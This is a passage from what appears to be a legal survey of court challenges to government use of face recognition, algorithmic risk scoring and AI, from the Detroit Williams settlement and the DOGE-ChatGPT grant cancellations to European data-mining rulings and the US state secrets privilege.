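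In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Officers had sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the state police, whose face recognition software ranked an old driving licence photo of Williams ninth among its possible matches. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime that someone else had committed.

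That June Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. At least two other Black Detroiters were also wrongly arrested after face recognition searches, and the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic sued for Williams in 2021. Detroit settled on 28 June 2024 on these terms:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
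- Before putting a match in a line-up, they must have independent evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.
- Williams receives $300,000, and the federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

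The rule on line-ups is the most useful part, because a witness who sees a line-up built around the software's best look-alike will tend to choose that person. The identification then seems to confirm the match without adding much evidence. But the agreement binds only Detroit and expires in 2028.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used a points system to list residents it thought likely to commit crimes. Deputies repeatedly went to their homes and cited some families for things like tall grass. Four residents sued in 2021. In December 2024 the office, which had already ended the programme, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights and paid $105,000.

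Criminal defendants can also demand information about the software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery suspect details of the face recognition system used to identify him, including its error rates.

### Grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, had chosen which grants to cancel. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual scholars sued in New York.

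In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon described how the two men reviewed the endowment's grants. Staff had already rated the grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. For grants that staff had marked as unconnected, one of the men, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation but never defined DEI. Neither man read the grant applications.

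ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, for restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for digitising recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, and objected to cancelling grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI. He also wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague overruled him and sent the notices under McDonald's name.

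None of this was public when the case began. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds, but she did not think the plaintiffs were likely to prove that DOGE had acted beyond its powers. The government then produced an administrative record of only 27 documents, with nothing about ChatGPT or how anyone had chosen the grants. She ordered a proper search, and the government handed over about 3,700 more. It withheld 96 as privileged, and she ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. With that evidence, the plaintiffs won on their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

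On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to help explain how grants related to DEI. She replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", because DOGE had chosen the tool and written the question. The government could not point to one case where Fox had disagreed with an answer and left the grant in place.

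That reasoning should also apply to other agencies that blame their software. Otherwise, the ruling does little to restrict AI. McMahon mocked ChatGPT's mistakes at length but wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications made sense. The cancellations were illegal because they aimed to cut off disfavoured views, and they would have been just as illegal if a perfectly accurate program or human staff had made the classifications.

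The ruling also shows how hard it is to win money in a federal lawsuit. Under the Tucker Act, claims for payment on a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government argued that this suit was one of them. McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution, not on their grant agreements. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and not to spend the money elsewhere on the basis of the cancellations, but she did not order immediate payment. In August 2026 a federal appeals court made a similar distinction in a case about frozen environmental and infrastructure grants (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). The government appealed McMahon's ruling to the Second Circuit on 6 July, so it could still be reversed.

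### Immigration enforcement

The clearest win against automated immigration enforcement involved a simple database search. In spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. It got roughly 6,400 hits and ended thousands of the records that students need to stay enrolled legally. Many of these students had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offence. They sued under the APA, arguing that federal rules allowed ICE to end a record only for specific reasons and that a database hit was not one of them. Dozens of judges ordered ICE to restore records, and on 25 April the government said it would restore them all while it wrote a new policy. The students won quickly because each could identify the record ICE had ended, the date it was ended and the rule at issue.

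No court has yet decided whether Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app, is legal. EPIC's suit is at an early stage, and in October the Illinois and Chicago case was still awaiting a ruling on the government's motion to dismiss. Before the app, ICE limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. DHS told *The Washington Post* that the app operates under "strict limits" on access, use and retention.

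The plaintiffs' best evidence may be how agents use the results of ICE and CBP's face-recognition app. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that the app cannot verify who someone is, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. If agents detain people on a match alone, they are doing what Detroit agreed to stop. Victims are unlikely to win damages from federal agents under Section 1983 or *Bivens*, so they depend on the APA and on court orders against future conduct.

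Cases about data analysis are further behind. In April 2025 Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform for ICE, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. No court appears to have ruled on it. The unions' suit over social media monitoring has survived a motion to dismiss, but the court has not yet considered the evidence.

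### Why these suits get further than military ones

People who lose a benefit or a job know they were affected, and the loss continues until somebody reverses it. The continuing loss also helps them get an injunction. McMahon held that *Lyons*, the chokehold case, did not bar the scholars from seeking one because the cancellation notices were still in force. People whom agents scanned once with Mobile Fortify lack that advantage.

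Secrecy has also been a smaller obstacle. Houston and Idaho relied on trade secrets, which protect a company's business, not national security. Judges could tell the agency to explain its decisions or stop using the formula, so they didn't have to choose between exposing the formula and dismissing the case. Immigration cases may be harder if the government argues that disclosure would help people evade enforcement.

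A judge can order an agency to send proper notice, hold a hearing or have a person check the result, without deciding how much care someone needs or who deserves a grant. Due process requires those steps even when Congress has not legislated on algorithms. The military, however, cannot hold a hearing for the people in a building before striking it, and the family in *Jaber* could not ask for one afterwards without asking a court to judge the strike.

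## Suing in courts outside the United States

Relatives of the men who died in the Khashamir strike also sued in Germany, because US drone signals pass through the American air base at Ramstein. In July 2025 Germany's highest court ruled against them, but only after working out a legal test for their claim and applying it, which the D.C. Circuit had refused to do in *Jaber*.

European courts let more people sue over surveillance than American courts do, and they have struck down several laws on automated analysis. Military cases mostly fail abroad too, but usually at a later stage, when judges have heard the legal argument and leave the decision to the government.

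### Challenging a law before it harms anyone

Under *Clapper*, a US court would have dismissed most of the European surveillance cases at the start, because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had watched them in particular. In Germany, people can file a constitutional complaint against a statute that is likely to affect them, even if officials have not yet used it. Several groups, including a journalists' union, filed one against a Hamburg law on police data analysis in November 2020, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

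In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided a law that let Hamburg's police analyze data automatically, although the police had never used that power. The court reasoned that judges must assess such a law by what it permits, including methods that the technology can't yet carry out. This reasoning is useful in AI cases because the software often changes faster than a lawsuit moves.

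Belgium lets associations ask its Constitutional Court to annul a law without any affected person taking part, according to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*.

In a Dutch case over a fraud-detection system called SyRI, the Hague District Court (2020) let four organisations sue, three of them simply because they promoted the general interest. It did not let two individual writers sue, because they had shown no concrete link between their own lives and the system. In the United States, by contrast, an association needs an injured member to sue.

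People in 46 countries can also apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once they have used up the legal remedies in their own country. Since *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the court has accepted that people may complain about secret surveillance without proving that they were surveilled. Under *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the surveillance system must be capable of affecting the person, and how much more they have to show depends on whether national law offers an effective remedy.

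### Proportionality review

When a government measure limits a right such as privacy, European judges usually ask four things about it:

1. Does it have a legitimate aim?
2. Can it help achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would something less intrusive work as well?
4. Do the benefits justify the harm to the people affected?

American judges ask much less under the rational-basis test, under which the Houston teachers' accuracy argument failed. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, also requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law", which in practice means that accessible and reasonably precise rules must limit what officials can do. When governments have lost AI cases, it has mostly been on this requirement or on the fourth question.

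#### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked records from Dutch agencies to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data. A risk model flagged people as worth investigating, and the authorities could keep a "risk report" on someone for two years without telling them.

The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the Hague District Court that the software was a simple decision tree and did not learn for itself. The judges said they could not check this but accepted it as a working assumption. They also found that the law allowed self-learning systems.

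The judges agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud, but they struck the law down in February 2020 because it was not "transparent and verifiable" enough to balance that goal fairly against privacy. As in Idaho, secrecy hurt the government instead of the plaintiffs. The state might have had a stronger case for secrecy, though, if it had been withholding military or intelligence information instead of a fraud model.

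The campaign group Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs, reported that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Dutch agencies still combine people's data, but under a stricter law. A new act took effect on 1 March 2025 for four existing partnerships that deal with problems such as organised crime, money laundering and domestic violence, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The trade news site Computable reported that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's law had not required. The trade union FNV, which had joined the SyRI case, opposed the act.

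#### Police data mining in Germany

Police in the state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, thousands of times a year to search previously separate databases for connections between people, places and events. The Hamburg law would have allowed much the same thing.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws on 16 February 2023. It accepted that automated analysis served a legitimate aim and could work, and that it was necessary because ordinary searches of police records would miss things. Both laws failed the last step of the proportionality test because they let police analyse almost unlimited data by any method, including self-learning AI, without requiring a specific threat.

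The judges ruled that police need a stronger reason to use the software when it draws on more data or is more powerful, error-prone or opaque. For the most intrusive analysis, police need an "identifiable danger" to something as important as a person's life or liberty, meaning that facts must already point to a particular threat. But if a law limits the data and methods so tightly that the software finds only what officers could have found more slowly, the ordinary rules on reusing police data may be enough.

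Hamburg's provision was void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023, provided officers wrote down their reasons each time and left out data from sources such as wiretaps and informants.

German legislators used the ruling as a guide to drafting new laws. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that the federal and state parliaments have since responded with widely varying rules, and that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. Bills in August 2026 would have extended automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police and the Federal Police. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argued that the bills did nothing to stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and left open how people could challenge the results.

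#### Airline passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to give governments their passengers' booking data. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to flag possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the EU's top court.

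The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive, but only by reading it very narrowly and limiting its powers to what is "strictly necessary" (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). For example, a government may collect data on all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

The judges also ruled that, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, governments may not use machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes this passage, in which the judges also objected to the opacity of AI. This rule is one of the clearest limits any court has put on a government's use of AI, but it is unclear how far it reaches. A government could train a model once, freeze it, have staff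 approve it, and argue that the model no longer changes itself. The judges' objection to opacity would count against that argument.

Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. The EU has since written the limit on internal flights into new legislation, which covers only the internal routes that each government selects.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

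Between 2017 and 2019 South Wales Police scanned an estimated 500,000 faces at public events and compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff. He was not on a watchlist, and the software would have deleted his image almost at once, but he could still sue because the police did not dispute that it had captured his face.

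In *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three points. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where to put the cameras. The force had wrongly assumed in its privacy assessment that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. It had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was.

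Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the potential benefits against the effect on him alone, which was minor. That method favours mass surveillance, since a system that scans half a million people may do very little to any one of them. A claimant who can't show serious personal harm has a better chance arguing that the rules are unclear, but the government can fix that by rewriting them.

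The police did not appeal, and London's force rewrote its policy. The new version, from September 2024, allows live facial recognition at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be there. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it. In February 2024 the cameras had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, but the claim covered only the later policy.

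The High Court rejected the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy fixed the problems found in *Bridges*. The claimants argued that police could still put cameras almost anywhere crowded, but the judges found that hotspots depended on crime data and intelligence, not on how many people walked past. The court excluded much of the claimants' evidence, including expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness, because the case was only about whether the policy was lawful. The claimants had not challenged it as disproportionate. Campaigners are backing an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

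London's police use live facial recognition more than ever. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised a statute to govern police facial recognition (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and police would need independent tests for bias (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. If Parliament passes the plan, it will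 probably restrain police more than *Bridges* did, though the case helped put the problem on the agenda.

### A protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester whom the state was prosecuting. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notice.

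In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Glukhin's claim that the police had used facial recognition to identify him, although he couldn't prove it. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or tell him about it. The court relied on how quickly the police had identified him and on the Russian government's failure to expressly deny using the technology. An American judge would probably have required more evidence.

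In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a protester whom police had found using facial recognition. The court called the technology highly intrusive and found no pressing need to use it on a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. Governments under the court's jurisdiction therefore need a strong reason to use facial recognition against protesters, as well as clear rules.

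The ruling did not restrain Russia, which had left the Convention system in 2022 and passed a law refusing to carry out new judgments. Moscow police have reportedly kept using the cameras to find protesters and men avoiding military service. The ruling matters more in countries that still accept the court's authority, but Thompson and Carlo's case shows that a police force with a detailed policy can satisfy judges there.

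### Closed hearings

Britain has an alternative to the state secrets privilege, the closed material procedure, which Parliament extended to ordinary civil cases in the Justice and Security Act 2013. It works like this:

1. The government asks the judge to allow closed hearings because open disclosure would damage national security.
2. The judge agrees only if this serves the fair and effective administration of justice.
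3. The claimant and their lawyers leave when the court considers the secret evidence.
4. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, stays to represent the claimant's interests. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss it with the claimant.
5. The judge may give two judgments, one public and one secret.

Claimants in closed proceedings can lose without learning why, and a special advocate who can't ask the client about an allegation may miss a simple answer to it. But the alternative may be no trial at all, and closed proceedings let an independent judge test the government's evidence. They might work fairly well for a classified AI system if the special advocate had technical help, because the important questions would be about error rates and procedures.

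A specialist British court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, often partly in private. People can complain without proof that they were spied on, and the tribunal can decide legal questions by assuming that the alleged facts are true. In February 2015 it held that the rules under which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, received data from American mass surveillance had been unlawful because they were secret. But the government had published enough about the rules during the case to make the practice lawful from then on, so GCHQ continued to receive the data.

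### Targeted killing in Israel

Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than any American court in setting rules for strikes. In 2002 two human rights groups petitioned it against the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The government argued that courts should not rule on the policy. In *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, wrote that judges must decide whether a killing is legal but should leave the choice between legal methods to commanders.

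The court did not ban the policy. It ruled that some killings are legal and some are not, depending on these conditions:

- The army must have strong and convincing information about who the person is and what they have done.
- It must not kill someone if it could use a less harmful method, such as arrest, without too much risk.
- The expected harm to nearby civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage.
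- An independent investigation must follow each strike on a civilian suspected of fighting, with compensation in suitable cases.

The conditions limit the army only to the extent that they are enforced. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* used leaked army documents to report that commanders had approved killing wanted men whom troops might have been able to arrest. The army denied violating the ruling, and the attorney general saw no grounds for a criminal investigation. The former soldier who leaked the documents went to prison.

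In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a name. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the report is accurate, the practice is very hard to reconcile with the first condition. No Israeli court appears to have ruled on it.

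### Arms exports

British and Dutch courts have heard arms-export cases that American judges would almost certainly have dismissed early. Advocacy groups could sue without an injured member, and judges could apply European export rules, which require a government to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment in serious violations of the laws of war.

The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group, challenged licences to export arms for Saudi Arabia's air campaign in Yemen. The High Court rejected its case in 2017 after considering secret as well as public evidence. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for the group without having to decide whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken the law. It held that the government had acted irrationally because it had not tried to assess this.

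The government stopped granting new licences for use in Yemen while it reconsidered, though it later admitted issuing some by mistake. In July 2020 it concluded that any violations had been "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. The group's win had paused new licensing for about a year and led to one extra assessment. The group sued again and lost in 2023.

The next British case was harder to win because the government had already done the assessment. In September 2024 it found a clear risk that Israel would use British equipment in violations in Gaza and suspended about 30 licences. It exempted F-35 fighter jet parts supplied to an international pool, arguing that a halt would disrupt the whole programme and endanger peace and security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, argued that the exemption broke international law.

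In June 2025 the High Court dismissed the case. It held that judges could not enforce treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law, and that ministers answerable to Parliament, rather than judges, had to decide whether Britain should put the F-35 programme at risk. This reasoning closely resembles the American political question doctrine.

Dutch judges went further at first. The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for F-35 parts, and three organisations, including Oxfam Novib, sued to stop shipments to Israel. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the state to stop within seven days. The government obeyed while it appealed, but parts could still go to other countries. Another Dutch court held that summer that the order did not prevent this, even if some parts might end up in Israel.

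On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, because that was the minister's job. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the ban in place in the meantime. The organisations' suit stopped the shipments for more than a year and a half, which no American suit over arms transfers has done, but it did not establish that judges may decide whether an ally is breaking the laws of war.

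These cases suggest a way to challenge exports of AI targeting software. A group would have the best chance if officials had licensed the software without assessing how the buyer had used similar tools. If the officials had written a careful assessment, a judge would probably defer to it.

### The Ramstein case

The Yemeni claimants argued that Germany had to protect them by making sure that the Americans used Ramstein lawfully, but they did not ask the German courts to condemn the United States. An appeal court partly accepted their argument in 2019 and ordered the government to do more, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2020.

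On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany can owe protection to people abroad whom another country attacks, if the case has a sufficient connection to German state power and there is a serious danger that the other country is systematically violating international law. The judges did not decide whether relaying signals through Ramstein was a sufficient connection, because the claimants did not meet the second condition. The United States takes a broader view than many other countries of whom it may target, but the judges thought the German government could reasonably consider that view defensible.

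Under this test, a claimant needs evidence of a pattern, not just proof that one strike killed the wrong people. For strikes planned with AI, most of that evidence would be in classified American files.

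## Getting evidence when the government claims secrecy

American courts often can't see the files that would settle a case about military or intelligence use of AI. The government can withhold them under the state secrets privilege, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result.

### A plane crash in Georgia

The modern rule comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of its nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, but offered to let them question the three surviving crew members about anything that wasn't classified.

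The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents privately. It refused, so he treated its negligence as proven and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and set out how the privilege works:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally. A private company can neither claim it nor waive it.
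2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
3. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should examine the claim.
4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the evidence stays out, however badly the plaintiff needs it.

The Court wrote that control over evidence "cannot be abdicated to the caprice of executive officers". But it also said that a judge who is satisfied that the secrecy claim is justified should not insist on seeing the documents, even in private. It upheld the Air Force's claim although no judge had read the report. The widows could have continued their suit without the report, but they settled.

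The Air Force declassified the report decades later. Goitein writes in *The State Secrets Sidestep* that the report did not mention the secret equipment but supported the widows' claim of negligence. A federal appeals court later suggested that other details might have been sensitive, such as the plane's ability to fly above 20,000 feet. Goitein replies that the Air Force could easily have blacked those out. One misleading secrecy claim doesn't show that most are misleading, but a judge who read the report would have caught this one.

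Criminal defendants have more leverage than civil plaintiffs. If prosecutors won't disclose secret evidence that the defence needs, they may have to drop the case. The *Reynolds* court refused to extend that rule to civil suits against the government, because there the government is the defendant. Someone arrested with the help of a secret AI system may therefore learn more about it than someone who sues over it.

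### Secret contracts

An older rule stops some suits before anyone asks for evidence. In *Totten v. United States* (1875), the estate of a Union spy sued for money it said President Lincoln had promised him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because both sides must have understood that the job would stay secret forever, so the lawsuit itself would break the agreement. Under *Reynolds*, by contrast, the judge removes the secret evidence and the case normally goes on.

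The government has often argued for a broader reading of *Totten*. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, filed in December 2025, quoted the Court's statement that public policy forbids any suit whose trial would inevitably reveal confidential matters. It also cited the case about nuclear storage in Hawaii, which did not involve a spying contract. Goitein considers that case an anomaly, and the Supreme Court has usually described *Totten* as a rule about espionage agreements.

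*Totten* may well bar a company that secretly adapts an AI model for covert operations from suing, even to get paid. An ordinary weapons contract with classified parts is different, as a case involving two aircraft makers showed.

### The cancelled stealth plane

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, now part of Boeing, to develop the A-12, a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. The contract had a fixed price of $4.8 billion, according to Courthouse News' *High Court Treats State Secrets With Kid Gloves*. The companies fell behind, and the government cancelled the contract in 1991. By then it had paid them $2.7 billion and they had spent $3.88 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets*.

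The government wanted about half of its money back. According to *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision* (Chesney, 2011), the companies argued that they were late only because officials had not shared their knowledge of stealth technology. A court could not test that argument without exposing stealth secrets.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. U.S.* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously decided that a proper remedy was to leave both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued. The companies kept what the government had paid them but could not collect any more. Justice Antonin Scalia admitted that this produced "rough, very rough, equity". The Court relied on its power over government contracts and said that *Reynolds* had little to do with the case.

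If an AI supplier accused the military of breaking a limit on use and the court gave neither side a remedy, the military could keep using the model and the supplier could keep its fees. A supplier that cares about the limit should therefore include in its contract a right to withdraw the model without having to prove a breach in court.

### Dismissals before any evidence

After the September 11 attacks, the government began asking courts to dismiss whole cases because their subject was secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men who said the CIA had sent them abroad for torture sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned the flights. The government wasn't a defendant, but it intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case 6 to 5. The government could also intervene and claim the privilege if the family of someone killed in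 a strike sued an AI company.

Courts have accepted three grounds for ending a case early:

- The plaintiff can't prove the basic claim without secret evidence.
- The defendant can't defend itself without secret evidence.
- Secret and public facts are so entangled that a trial would risk disclosure.

Goitein argues that only the first resembles an ordinary privilege, and that even then judges should wait to dismiss until both sides have identified the evidence. Under an ordinary privilege, such as the one covering a therapist's notes, the trial goes on without the evidence, whichever side that hurts. She objects most to dismissals that protect the government's own defence, because the government chooses whether to claim secrecy and the plaintiff is always the one harmed.

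The government's best argument comes from *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a suit by a rejected job applicant. The judges had read a secret statement showing that the FBI had a lawful reason to reject him, and they thought it would be a "mockery of justice" to let a jury decide otherwise. That argument is persuasive when a judge has seen the proof, but much less so when the government merely predicts that it will need secret evidence.

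The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used public evidence to build a case against Upstream, an NSA programme that copies and searches internet traffic on the main cables into and out of the United States. The foundation's expert testified that the NSA had almost certainly copied some of its traffic, because that traffic travels over all of those cables. The government's expert replied that the NSA could in theory filter it out.

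In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the Fourth Circuit found this evidence of standing strong enough to go to trial, unlike the evidence in *Clapper*. But it dismissed the case 2 to 1 because the majority thought the government could not answer the evidence without revealing which links it monitored and how. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. A challenger to AI surveillance could face the same problem. An engineer may be able to show from public facts that a system must have processed the plaintiff's data, but the government's answer may be secret.

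### Secrets that the public already knows

Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner, was the first al-Qaeda suspect the CIA took to its secret prisons. It had mistaken him for a senior leader, and its interrogators waterboarded him 83 times in a month. Polish prosecutors later investigated whether Polish officials had helped the CIA, and Zubaydah asked an American court to make two former CIA contractors testify for that investigation. By then the European Court of Human Rights had found beyond reasonable doubt that the CIA held him in Poland, and a former Polish president had acknowledged the prison.

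In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government keep the location of a CIA detention site secret and ordered the case dismissed. The Court accepted that official confirmation could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services, and that a statement by former CIA contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the government wanted to impede a Polish investigation and avoid embarrassment.

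Scholars disagree about how much the Abu Zubaydah ruling changed. Murphy, in *The Chamber of Secrets*, argues that the Court effectively stopped reviewing secrecy claims and revived the old English Crown privilege, which English judges abandoned in 1968. That seems too strong, because the case was only a request for evidence and included no claim that could have continued without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) notes that the majority called it a "narrow evidentiary dispute", and that four justices suggested Abu Zubaydah could try again with questions that didn't point to Poland. Only Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito wanted judges to give the government "utmost deference".

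The point about contractors matters most for AI. If a plaintiff called a Palantir engineer to confirm that Maven had helped choose targets in Iran, the government could claim the state secrets privilege, and press coverage of Maven's role probably wouldn't defeat the claim.

In March 2025 a judge sought details of flights that had taken Venezuelans to El Salvador under a wartime deportation law, to find out whether officials had defied his order to stop the deportations. The government tried to withhold them. According to NOTUS's *Trump Officials Invoked the ‘State Secrets Privilege’ to Block Courts*, its lawyers wrote that "no further information will be provided". In April the Supreme Court lifted the judge's order because the men had sued in the wrong place, a reason unrelated to the secrecy claim.

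### Fifteen years of *Fazaga*

The longest-running recent case concerns Craig Monteilh, a paid FBI informant who spied on mosques in southern California in 2006 and 2007. Three Muslim men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had told Monteilh to gather information on Muslims in general. The FBI replied that the operation had focused on fewer than 25 people and had proper grounds, but that the names and the reasons were secret. In 2012 a judge dismissed most of the case.

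The men relied on section 1806(f) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows a judge to examine secret surveillance records privately and decide whether the surveillance was legal. The Ninth Circuit held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *F.B.I. v. Fazaga* (2022), decided the day after *Zubaydah*, because it thought the two could operate side by side. Goitein calls this incoherent, since a judge can't both read the secret files and not read them.

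The Court left open when the government's need for secret evidence justifies dismissal. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that a judge must first check, in private, whether the secret evidence gives the government a valid defence. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) objects that this would use privileged information to decide the case, when the purpose of the privilege is to remove that information from the case.

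From June 2025 the main witness, Monteilh, sent letters saying that he had lied, that the plaintiffs' lawyers knew it, and that the FBI had followed specific evidence. He now says he arranged the lawsuit as revenge for the FBI letting him go to prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers see no reason to believe him and point out that the letters are unsworn.

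On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back to the trial court to consider these developments, according to the docket for *No. 25-430*. It did not say whether the Ninth Circuit had been right about the privilege, but the Ninth Circuit's test no longer binds anyone. No court has ruled on whether the FBI's operation was legal. A case over a secret AI programme may also depend on a single insider, so plaintiffs need documents or a second witness in case that person changes their account.

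### How often the government claims the privilege

Researchers disagree about how often the government claims the privilege, largely because they count different things. For *State Secrets and the Limits of National Security Litigation* (2007), the law professor Robert Chesney collected published court decisions since *Reynolds* and concluded that the Bush administration used the privilege in much the same way as its predecessors since the 1970s. He thought yearly totals meant little because the number of lawsuits that might expose secrets also varies each year.

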